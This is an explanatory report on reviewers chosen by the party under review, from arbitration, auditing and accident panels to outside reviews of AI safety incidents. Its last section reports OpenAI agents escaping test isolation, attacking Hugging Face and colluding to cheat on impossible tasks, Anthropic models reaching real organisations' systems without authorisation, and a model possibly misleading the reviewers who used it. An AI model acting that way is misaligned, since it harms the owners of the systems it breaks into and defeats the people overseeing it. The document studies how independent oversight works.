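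| Reviewer | Who selects | What the reviewer discloses | Who can object | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected judge in *Caperton* | Voters, after heavy spending by one litigant | No special statement; campaign filings showed the spending | The other litigant | The objector must show a serious risk of bias |
| Special litigation committee | The company's board | Ties, in its report; more if the shareholders obtain documents | The shareholders who sued | The company must show independence, good faith and a reasonable investigation |
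| Statutory inquiry panel in the UK | A minister | Interests and associations, to the minister | People affected, through a court | The objector must show that the appointment was unlawful |
| Corporate monitor | The company proposes and the Justice Department approves | Certificates that there are no current ties and no recent employment | Officials involved in the approval | No formal burden, but candidates must satisfy the officials |
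| Auditor of a US public company | A committee of independent directors | Relevant relationships, every year, to that committee | The committee and regulators | A regulator must prove a breach before it can impose a penalty |

### Two accident panels

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 workers. That August the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an independent panel to review its safety culture. BP appointed an eleven-member panel chaired by former secretary of state James Baker. It included an official of the refinery workers' union, and so had a member from the group that had suffered most.

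The Baker Panel's January 2007 report on all five of BP's American refineries was severe. The panel found that BP had not provided effective leadership on preventing fires, explosions and leaks, and had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its plants were safe. But the panel's remit did not include the causes of the Texas City explosion or who was to blame for it. The Chemical Safety Board examined the causes itself, and its March 2007 report connected the disaster with cost-cutting by BP's management. Readers of the Baker Panel's report alone would have learned a lot about BP's safety culture without getting a full explanation of the deaths.

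BP also accepted the panel's recommendation to appoint an independent expert to monitor its progress for five years, and it gave the job to a panel member, Duane Wilson. He already knew the refineries and the recommendations, so choosing him saved time. The Justice Department's two-year ban would have prevented one of its monitors from taking a similar job. Nothing suggests that the prospect of this job softened the panel's findings, but a rule against such appointments would have removed that possibility.

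The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. That same day, the administrator of NASA, the American space agency, activated an investigation board under a plan the agency had drawn up after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The plan reserved most seats for the holders of particular posts, such as the heads of military safety offices, and the administrator named a retired admiral, Harold Gehman, as chair. When seats are assigned to posts before an accident happens, nobody can pick those members for their views on it, an advantage few other procedures have.

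The board's other ties to NASA drew immediate criticism in Congress. Under its original charter, NASA supplied the staff and the board reported to the agency's administrator. Over the following weeks NASA rewrote the charter to give the board more control over its work and its report, and Gehman brought in staff from outside the agency. New members with no connection to the shuttle programme joined, including a Nobel-winning physicist. Gehman also asked NASA to remove managers who had worked on Columbia's last flight from the teams supporting the investigation, and the agency eventually did.

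The board still had one tie to NASA, which put its civilian members on the payroll. This exempted the board from the open-meeting rules for outside advisers, so it could deliberate in private and witnesses could speak more candidly, but it also left the board open to criticism for being financially linked to NASA. The board's report, in August 2003, nevertheless concluded that NASA's organisational culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing.

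BP and NASA both received harsh reports from panels they had appointed themselves. But each panel worked under intense public attention and alongside outsiders with power of their own (the Chemical Safety Board in BP's case and Congress in NASA's). The two cases therefore provide little evidence of how such a panel behaves when few people are watching. The Columbia board is more useful as evidence that an organisation can give up some control over a panel after its work has begun. BP could have done something similar by widening its panel's remit to cover the explosion.

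### What can replace an opposing party

Reversing the burden of proof makes reviewers prove their independence, rather than leaving outsiders to disprove it. This works only if someone can refuse the reviewers something they want. A Delaware judge can refuse to end the lawsuit, but a plant operator that publishes its engineers' report on an explosion may not need anyone's permission. A regulator or insurer could create the same pressure by declining to rely on the report until the engineers had accounted for their ties. Someone would still have to check that account, as the shareholders' lawyers did in *Oracle*.

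Outside approval can block a candidate with obvious conflicts, but it is less effective against a company's preference for like-minded experts. The plant operator could propose three engineers who have no financial ties to it but already think its valve is safe. The approving body therefore needs the power to reject the whole list and some knowledge of the technical disagreement. It must also have no stake in the result. A minister's approval adds little protection when the panel is reviewing the minister's own department. Even an approver on the side opposing the company can cause suspicion, as Christie's choice of Ashcroft's firm shows.

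Rotation suits continuing work such as audits, where familiarity grows over the years. The equivalent for panels that sit once would be a limit on how often a company may hire the same people. Such a limit would have applied to the arbitrator in the French case, whom one corporate group appointed 51 times. It is harder to apply in fields with very few experts, and it does not affect a reviewer's first appointment.

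A cooling-off period addresses the hope of future work more directly. The monitors' version is stronger than the auditors' one-year rule because it binds the company as well as the individual, and covers affiliation as well as employment. The length of the period should reflect how often the company needs reviewers, because a two-year ban has almost no effect if the next comparable job would not have come up for five years. A cooling-off period also cannot stop a reviewer from hoping for work from the company's competitors, who may prefer someone with a reputation for gentle reports.

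Publication lets people object even if they have no formal right to, as the Grenfell survivors did. To be useful, it has to cover the reviewers' instructions and access to evidence as well as their ties. Oracle's committee wrote more than a thousand pages but left out the donations that mattered most, so a long report doesn't guarantee full disclosure. The auditors' rule on public letters would be easy to copy here. If a company dismissed a reviewer or removed part of a report, the reviewer could publish an account of the disagreement without the company's permission.

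## Does selection by one side change findings, and does disclosure correct it?

Lawmakers require arbitrators, directors and auditors to disclose their ties because they expect that a reviewer chosen by one side may reach different findings. This is hard to test because, if the marine surveyor rules for the grain merchant that appointed her, she may have favoured it or it may have had the better case. If she did favour it, she may have agreed with it before it appointed her, hoped for another appointment, or seen mostly the evidence it wanted her to see.

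Researchers can rarely separate these explanations using ordinary case records, because merchants do not pick surveyors at random. Some researchers have instead assigned experts to sides at random, and others have studied real procedures in which selection is partly random.

### Forensic experts who did not choose their side

When American courts decide how dangerous a sex offender still is, the prosecution and the defence may each hire an expert. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ran an experiment that the experts believed was ordinary paid work. They offered 118 experienced psychiatrists and psychologists a two-day training workshop in exchange for later consulting, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. They then paid 108 experts to review the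 same offenders' files, telling some that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had.

Each expert scored four real offenders on two common scales. The Static-99R is a statistical tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. The PCL-R measures psychopathic traits and leaves more to the expert's judgement.

The experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. The largest gap between the two groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations. With that gap, if the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly picked prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly picked defence expert about 73% of the time. The other gaps were smaller, and the bias was much stronger on the more subjective scale.

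The experts all read the same files and none chose which side to work for, so neither the merits of the cases nor the experts' earlier views can explain the result. Researchers call this adversarial allegiance, a tendency to see a case the way one's client does. The experiment does not rule out that some of the effect came from experts hoping for more work from the same lawyers. Because the researchers compared the two sides only with each other, they could not tell which group strayed further from a neutral reading.

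Field studies had already found such patterns in real cases, but *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that those studies cannot identify the cause. A prosecutor may simply hire psychologists who give everyone high scores.

Later results are mixed. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes Canadian studies in which PCL-R scores also differed according to who had appointed the expert. But two teams used the same letters from supposed clients to test whether allegiance affects judgements about a witness's credibility, and only one found the effect.

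Otzipka and Volbert ran an experiment in Germany with 159 people trained in assessing credibility. Each participant first received a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, assigned at random. They all read the same ambiguous file on a suspected case of child sexual abuse, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the allegations were to be true. Those working for the defence gave an average rating of about 20, compared with 27 for the alleged victim's lawyer and 28 for the court. These differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

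The participants also listed the evidence that had persuaded them. On a scale from −1 (all of it favouring the defence) to +1 (all of it favouring the victim), the lists from the defence's experts scored 0.19 lower than those from the experts for the victim's lawyer. This gap only just reached statistical significance. The researchers had taught half the participants a structured method for comparing rival explanations, but it did not noticeably reduce the bias.

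This is weaker evidence than the American experiment. More than half the participants were students, who received a small shopping voucher or course credit. The study also had fewer than the 206 people the researchers had originally wanted, so it could have missed a modest effect. The letters also contained arguments for the client's side, so the experts differed in what they had read as well as in whom they worked for.

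That makes the experiment harder to interpret, but also more like an investigation in which the client briefs the experts. The defence's experts, who had read only arguments against the allegations, rated the case's difficulty at about 35 out of 100. The court's experts, who had read arguments on both sides, rated it at 48. An engineer who hears only the plant operator's account of an explosion may likewise think the cause is simple.

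### Arbitrators and the party that named them

Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, ran a similar test by surveying arbitration professionals from around the world. Sergio Puig explains on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog that they asked practising arbitrators to imagine an appointment, and told a randomly chosen group, but not the rest, which party had made it. They found that arbitrators were predisposed to favour the party that had appointed them.

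Puig separates this affiliation effect from the selection effect, in which a party picks someone who already agrees with it. Not telling arbitrators which party appointed them would address only the affiliation effect.

The respondents faced no consequences for their survey answers, and they didn't have to persuade colleagues or sign an award. Puig also acknowledges that the experiment could not measure how individual leanings affect a whole tribunal's decision. Opposite leanings may offset each other on a tribunal, which could not happen on the plant operator's panel.

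Evidence from real tribunals comes mainly from dissenting opinions. In 2009 the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg examined 150 published decisions in disputes between foreign investors and states. *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*, Brower's critical reply, reports that 34 of them had a dissent, nearly always by the losing party's appointee. In *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (2015), van den Berg stands by his finding that every separate opinion by a party-appointed arbitrator came from the losing party's appointee.

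If it made no difference who appointed an arbitrator, the winners' appointees would have written about half of these dissents. Chance cannot plausibly explain a split this lopsided, but the count does not show what caused it. The same pattern would appear even if every arbitrator voted sincerely, as long as states picked arbitrators who read investment treaties narrowly and investors picked arbitrators who read them broadly.

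The count also leaves out the 116 decisions, more than three-quarters of the total, that had no dissent. When one side clearly lost such a case, its own appointee accepted the result. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that party-appointed arbitrators always act as advocates, although some may have agreed to sign in exchange for a smaller award.

Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, argues that most empirical claims of bias among party appointees are deeply flawed. She adds that legal rules often allow more than one answer, so a decision-maker's outlook will inevitably have some influence. Her criticism of method applies strongly to counts of dissents, which cannot separate outlook from loyalty. It applies less to Puig and Strezhnev, because random assignment gives both groups of arbitrators a similar mix of outlooks.

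### Employers that come back

Employment arbitration is a better place to look for the effect of possible future work on arbitrators, because many employers return to arbitration and most employees do not. *Employment Arbitration* (Amsler 1997, published under her former name, Lisa Bingham) examined 270 commercial and employment awards from 1993 and 1994. It counted an employer as a repeat player if it appeared more than once in the sample. Repeat players won significantly more often than employers that appeared once. When they lost, they paid on average 11% of what the employee had claimed, compared with 48% for the other employers.

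*An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) covers far more cases, because the California law requires arbitration companies to publish their results. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), the largest provider in the field, complied by publishing its employment cases from the whole country. Colvin found 1,213 awards from 2003 to 2007 under procedures that employers had written. He counted any payment to the employee, however small, as a win. Employees won 31.6% of their cases against one-time employers but only 16.9% against repeat employers. Counting losses as zero, they received an average of $40,546 from one-time employers and $16,134 from repeat employers.

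These gaps do not prove that arbitrators favour regular customers. A large employer may treat its staff more fairly. It may also resolve strong complaints through an internal grievance procedure, settle those it expects to lose, and hire better lawyers to fight the rest. Arbitrators would then see mostly weak claims, and even impartial ones would reject most of them. Indisputably's *New California Data on Employment Arbitration* raises this possibility, which has to be taken seriously because 59% of the AAA cases settled.

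Colvin reasoned that these advantages should help an employer before any arbitrator, while an arbitrator's hope of future work, or an employer's skill at finding friendly arbitrators, should matter most when the two meet more than once. So he looked only at repeat employers and compared cases in which the employer and arbitrator met once with cases in which they met repeatedly. Employees won 18.6% of the 628 single-meeting cases and 12.0% of the 216 repeat-meeting cases. At the higher rate, they would have won about 40 of those 216 cases instead of about 26.

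Employer size could still explain part of this gap. A company with fifty cases is much more likely to meet the same arbitrator twice than a company with two, and it probably also has better lawyers and a more thorough grievance procedure. Colvin's statistical model accounted for whether an employer was a repeat player, and employees' odds of winning were still 40% lower when the employer and arbitrator met more than once. But the model treated a company with two cases the same as one with fifty. A stricter test would compare a single employer's results before arbitrators it met once with its results before those it met again.

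Luck could also have contributed, since an employer may return to an arbitrator because it won the first time. Colvin counted that first case as a repeat too, so an impartial arbitrator who happened to start with a weak claim could seem to favor the employer. To check this, he repeated the comparison, counting only the second and later meetings as repeats. Employees won 11.4% of those 123 cases and 17.9% of the others, a similar gap but a less certain one statistically.

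Subtracting these figures from the earlier ones gives an employee win rate of about 13% in first meetings, close to the 11.4% in later ones. If luck alone had made the first results so good for employers, employees should have done better in later meetings. They did not, which suggests that employers were returning to arbitrators who favoured them, or that the largest employers had an advantage throughout. But employees won only about 14 of the later cases, so a few different results would change this comparison.

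Before an arbitrator who heard more than one of the employer's cases, employees without a lawyer won 8.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for employees with a lawyer. Lawyers turning down weak cases may explain part of that difference.

*Empirically Investigating the Source of the Repeat Player Effect in Consumer Arbitration* (Chandrasekher and Horton, 2019) describes the repeat-player effect as well established in studies that control for other factors. According to Chandrasekher and Horton, researchers had not tested whether companies win because they have learned how arbitration works or because of the kind of companies they are. Comparing win rates will not settle that question unless the cases are otherwise alike.

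### Striking names from a random list

The arbitration procedure for disputes between American investors and their brokers comes closer to holding the case fixed. FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, randomly draws a list of potential arbitrators by computer, typically ten for each seat. Since 2007 each side has been able to strike a limited number of names, at first four from each list. Each side then ranks the rest, and the person with the best combined ranking gets the seat. Arbitrators earn a fee only when the parties choose them.

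Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied 4,699 investor cases from 1998 to 2019. They measured how generous each arbitrator was compared with others who heard similar cases in the same place and period. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

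Such estimates are noisy because many arbitrators heard only a few cases. Case features explained 19% of the variation in awards, and adding the arbitrators' identities raised this to 55%. But when the researchers randomly shuffled the arbitrators among the cases, the figure still reached 37%, so about half of the rise came from fitting many arbitrators to few cases. The researchers had already shrunk the 14-point estimate to allow for this noise.

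For 536 cases, Egan and colleagues also had the full lists of arbitrators from which the parties had chosen. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were roughly 50% more likely to be selected than those who gave above-average awards. Industry-friendly arbitrators would have no such advantage if investors and brokers were equally good at striking unfriendly names.

Everyone on a list was a candidate for the same dispute, so a brokerage firm's habit of settling its weak cases cannot explain why the friendlier candidates were chosen. Better lawyers can explain it, but they are part of how selection works, because they know which names to strike. When investors hired lawyers who specialised in this kind of arbitration, their arbitrators were about 8 percentage points more generous than those of investors who represented themselves. The firms' advantage also shrank after the 2007 change ended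 unlimited strikes.

The researchers measured generosity from the cases that arbitrators were chosen to hear, so any arbitrators who regularly got weak claims would seem harsher than they were. To correct for this, they used the distance between an arbitrator's home and the hearing, which affects whether the arbitrator serves but should not affect what the investor deserves. The correction barely changed the results. But the researchers compared arbitrators only with one another, so the data do not show what a fair award would have been.

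Egan and colleagues built a mathematical model to estimate the effect of competition for appointments. Each arbitrator in the model has a view of the fair award but loses work if firms think that award is too high. Investors do not know enough to strike the arbitrators who are harsh on them, so all arbitrators shade their awards towards the industry. The researchers estimate that selecting arbitrators without the parties' input would raise the average award by $60,000, or 8 percentage points. About 60% of this increase would come from removing the effect of firms' skill at striking names, and 40% from removing the shading.

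The lists show that friendly arbitrators are selected, but the 40% figure depends on the model's assumptions about what arbitrators want. If those assumptions are right, some well-meant reforms would hurt investors. For example, doubling arbitrators' pay would cut the average award by about $45,000, because each appointment would be worth more and arbitrators would have more reason to please the side that knows their record.

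The same reasoning explains why party selection works better between unions and employers. Both know the arbitrators and strike anyone who leans too far toward the other side, which gives arbitrators a reason to stay in the middle. An engineer on the plant operator's panel has even less reason to do so than a securities arbitrator, because nobody but the operator can strike the engineer.

### Auditors who stopped depending on their clients

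The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, according to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie). The researchers moved 233 plants to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one.

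The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor. A central fund paid auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of measurement and left a modest profit. An independent technical agency then visited some of the plants, usually within a couple of weeks, to measure the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate readings.

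The auditors whom the plants chose and paid had systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were typically higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants falsely passed. The plants then cut their emissions, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

This is the strongest evidence that a reviewer's dependence on the client can change findings in real work. The plants that moved to the new system were chosen at random, so the two groups should have been alike at the start. The researchers also had independent measurements to compare with the reports, so they could tell when an auditor had understated a plant's smoke. Nobody had such a check in the employment or securities cases, where an arbitrator may have good reasons for a low award.

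The trial does not show which part of the package had the largest effect. Random assignment stopped plants from picking lenient auditors. Central payment and assignment together removed the reason to please a client, while repeat measurements raised the risk of getting caught. An organisation that copied only the central fund could not count on the same result. Honest but slightly biased reviewers would also have less room to improve than the auditors in Gujarat, where the old system was largely corrupt.

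### When disclosure makes advice worse

The Gujarat reforms changed who chose and paid the auditors. Arbitral rules mostly leave the selection method unchanged and require disclosure instead, as do the rules of many other professions. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure is part of virtually every conflict-of-interest policy.

Some experiments suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had some participants estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high, and the researchers varied whether the estimators knew this. Estimators generally discounted a conflicted adviser's figures too little, even when they knew about the conflict. Disclosure could also lead advisers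 to exaggerate more.

The three researchers offered two explanations for the exaggeration and examined them further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may also feel morally free to exaggerate more. The surveyor, for example, might worry less about favoring the merchant once she has told the shipowner about her work for it.

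One fair objection to the coin-guessing experiments is that the participants are strangers with no reputation to protect. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars with advisers who did have reputations to protect. They report that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Such competition offers little reassurance when the client is the party under review, because that party may prefer the adviser most favorable to it.

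Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) review the disagreement. Some researchers argue that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harmful effects outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real conflicts are seldom so clear. A reader who learns that an engineer once worked for the plant operator still does not know whether her report is wrong, or by how much.

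Disclosure is easier to act on in arbitration than in the 2005 experiment. The estimators in the experiment could only adjust their guesses, whereas the shipowner can object to the surveyor before she has decided anything. It only has to judge whether her ties are serious enough to justify a challenge, not how much they might distort an award. She also risks losing the appointment if she accepts work that she will later have to disclose. So the experiments are a poor guide to disclosure combined with a right to object, but a better one to a statement of interests printed at the front of a finished report, where the reader can only guess how much to discount the findings.

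The securities cases suggest that information about reviewers helps people who can act on it, and that a right to object does little for people who lack that information. Investors could strike names whether or not they knew anything about the arbitrators, but those with specialist lawyers ended up with more generous ones. In Egan and colleagues' model, allowing more strikes would help informed investors and hurt the rest.

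Publishing reviewers' past decisions might help, but it could also distort new ones. Klement and Neeman (2013), in *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, show this with a mathematical model. Suppose the surveyor has ruled for the merchant in three cases, and the merchant deserves to win the fourth. If everyone can see her record, she may rule against the merchant to avoid looking biased. This risk is probably smaller where one side already knows the record. Brokerage firms reportedly keep their own lists of arbitrators to strike, so publication would mainly help investors learn what the firms already know.

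### How far the results carry to investigators

None of these researchers studied accident investigators. Each result applies to them only if they face the same pressure and have similar freedom to give in to it.

| Evidence | Source of bias it bears on | How well it carries to investigators |
|---|---|---|
| American forensic experts with the same files | Loyalty after hiring, perhaps with some hope of more work | Well, when the findings depend on judgement |
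| German credibility experts with different letters | One-sided briefing, along with loyalty | Only as a hint, because the effect was small and uncertain |
| Arbitrators in survey experiments | Loyalty after hiring | Partly, because the appointments were imaginary |
| Dissents in investment cases | Choice of like-minded people, loyalty and hope of more work, all mixed together | Poorly, because a one-sided panel has no rival appointee |
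| Employment awards | Hope of more work and choice of friendly arbitrators, mixed with the employer's size | Weakly, because employers' other advantages may explain much of the gap |
| Securities arbitrators on random lists | Choice of like-minded people; hope of more work only through the model | Well as to the direction of the effect, but not its size |
| Pollution auditors in Gujarat | Choice of lenient reviewers and hope of more work, together | Well, when someone can repeat the measurements |
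| Coin-jar experiments | None directly; they test disclosure as a remedy | Well for disclosures that readers see only after the work is done |

Investigators both measure and judge. If engineers report that a valve failed at a certain pressure, another laboratory can test a valve of the same type, much as the technical agency in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. Judging whether managers should have replaced the valve years earlier is more like scoring a psychopathic trait. Reasonable experts can disagree about it, so bias is harder to detect. A biased panel would probably report the pressure correctly but judge the managers too generously.

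Investigators may have less to gain from pleasing a client than auditors or arbitrators do, because plants need regular audits but seldom need a second explosion investigated. A consulting engineer can still hope for other work from the operator or its competitors. A university scientist who serves once may not care about future work, but the forensic experiment suggests that she could still come to see the case as her client does.

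Researchers have studied control over scope and evidence less than any other route to bias. In the American forensic experiment everyone read the same files, and the securities researchers compared candidates for the same case. These designs made it easier to isolate the effects of hiring and selection, but they removed the client's power to decide what the experts see. Only the German letters came close to testing the effect of that power. A better test would have two groups of engineers review the same accident, one with the full file and the other with documents chosen by the operator's lawyers.

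## Who has reviewed AI developers' safety incidents, and who chose them?

OpenAI first gave the researchers who reviewed its Hugging Face incident a narrow selection of its records and later a much fuller set, which made their review a rough version of that test. It is one of the few outside reviews of a particular AI safety incident. The clearest cases up to December 2026 come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and each company chose its own reviewers. Outsiders have done much more work evaluating AI models and the companies' own risk assessments, and some of these people also review incidents.

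### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited three researchers to study the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had got around their isolation during a test of hacking skills and worked together to cheat. Two of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and took part under a contract with METR.

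Wijk and colleagues agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and expected to spend two days on site. In a first report to the company, they raised questions about how it had compiled its data, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they still found the records incomplete, so they returned on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days. They published their findings on 26 August.

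The extra days gave the researchers much better evidence. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which record what an agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some the researchers already had. These came from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The researchers traced 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had only the company's narrower selection.

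OpenAI chose the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had published the day before in a proposal for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The researchers found that it had, because many of its tasks were impossible and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but it also shifts some attention from the models to the test.

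METR's proposal had also called for investigators to ask how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, but the agreement left out all three questions. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. Nor did it cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had disclosed publicly. Unlike the Baker Panel, which could criticise BP's safety culture but not explain the explosion, the researchers at OpenAI could explain much of the incident but not assess how the company handled it.

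OpenAI was fairly open with the reviewers, within limits. Nine of its researchers spoke with them in some depth, and the company supplied more data when asked. The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, although they saw no sign that it had removed anything.

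OpenAI could not redact a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They also revised the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They state at the top of the report that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Outside readers have to trust this statement because they cannot compare the two versions.

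METR does not charge developers for such assessments. The roughly $400,000 in free credits paid for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that did much of the researchers' reading. The same model also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Because the investigation used up the credits, the gift itself is less worrying than how much the researchers relied on a tool made by the company under review.

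In a footnote, the three researchers disclosed non-financial pressures on their work. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the researchers knew they might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

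The researchers' concern resembles an arbitrator's hope of another appointment, although they worried about losing access rather than fees, and about outside investigations in general as well as their own. The footnote does not identify the judgement calls, so it is still hard for a reader to tell whether they softened a criticism. But the researchers volunteered the information, whereas Cofely spent months getting comparable facts out of Bingham.

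### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own records. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

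On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and announced that METR would investigate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* gives the length of the engagement as eight weeks, extendable if both sides agree. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. These terms were broader than OpenAI's in July, since METR could at least look for a wider pattern, which the Hugging Face agreement had ruled out.

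The inquiry brought the fourth incident to light before METR had reported anything. SecurityWeek reports that in August, while compiling material for METR, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed. The incident was in that batch. Preparing to show records to an outsider can evidently make a company check them more carefully, even if the company chose the outsider.

Eight weeks from the announcement was early November, but METR does not appear to have published a report on the incidents by December 2026. METR's list of its publications up to 5 November includes none, though this is weak evidence because the list omits the Hugging Face report. The two sides may also have extended the inquiry.

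The first three incidents all took place in a test environment run by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for Anthropic. Irregular conducted a parallel investigation. It may well know the environment better than anyone else, but it had an obvious interest in the result because it was also examining its own possible mistakes.

Developers do not control every investigation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, publicly reported another incident from its own testing of an Anthropic model, so disclosure did not depend on Anthropic hiring a reviewer. Anthropic said it would also assess the transcripts itself.

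### Employee-like access and Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. Negotiations over the terms were difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, reports that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak.

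On 15 October, Anthropic announced the result of its talks with METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, generally, the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* attributes the restriction on architecture to Anthropic's fear of leaks, since the evaluators may also work for its competitors.

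METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) presents this as the top level of a system with three tiers:

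- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticise publicly.
- **Third tier:** evaluators have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR was the only one at this level in October.

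If SecureBio published nothing critical, it might have found nothing to criticize, or Anthropic might have withheld approval. METR does not need that approval, so a reader needs to know an evaluator's tier to interpret a lack of published criticism.

But the tiers do not cover all of METR's work for Anthropic. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the company's claims about AI systems that automate research. Under the review's terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, much as OpenAI could in August. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what Anthropic had removed.

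Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Both have inside access, but Anthropic chooses its evaluators and decides how much each may see, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

### Accenture, a business partner and a paid evaluator

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 18 September 2026) describes a broad role that includes testing models, trying to defeat their safeguards and checking whether they behave as intended. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic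 will pay Accenture directly but wants pooled or government money to fund evaluators in the long run.

Anthropic and Accenture were already doing business together. In December 2025, they announced a joint business group, which would train about 30,000 staff to use Claude and help clients adopt it (Anthropic, 2025). Amodei said tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and called this "our largest ever deployment" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) mentions a similar deal between Accenture and OpenAI a week earlier.

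Anthropic's criteria for independence, set out in October, rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could probably lose Anthropic's fees without much harm, just as Brigitte Stern did not need appointments from Venezuela. But Accenture also earns money by helping clients use Claude. If its subsidiary Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, the finding could hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's.

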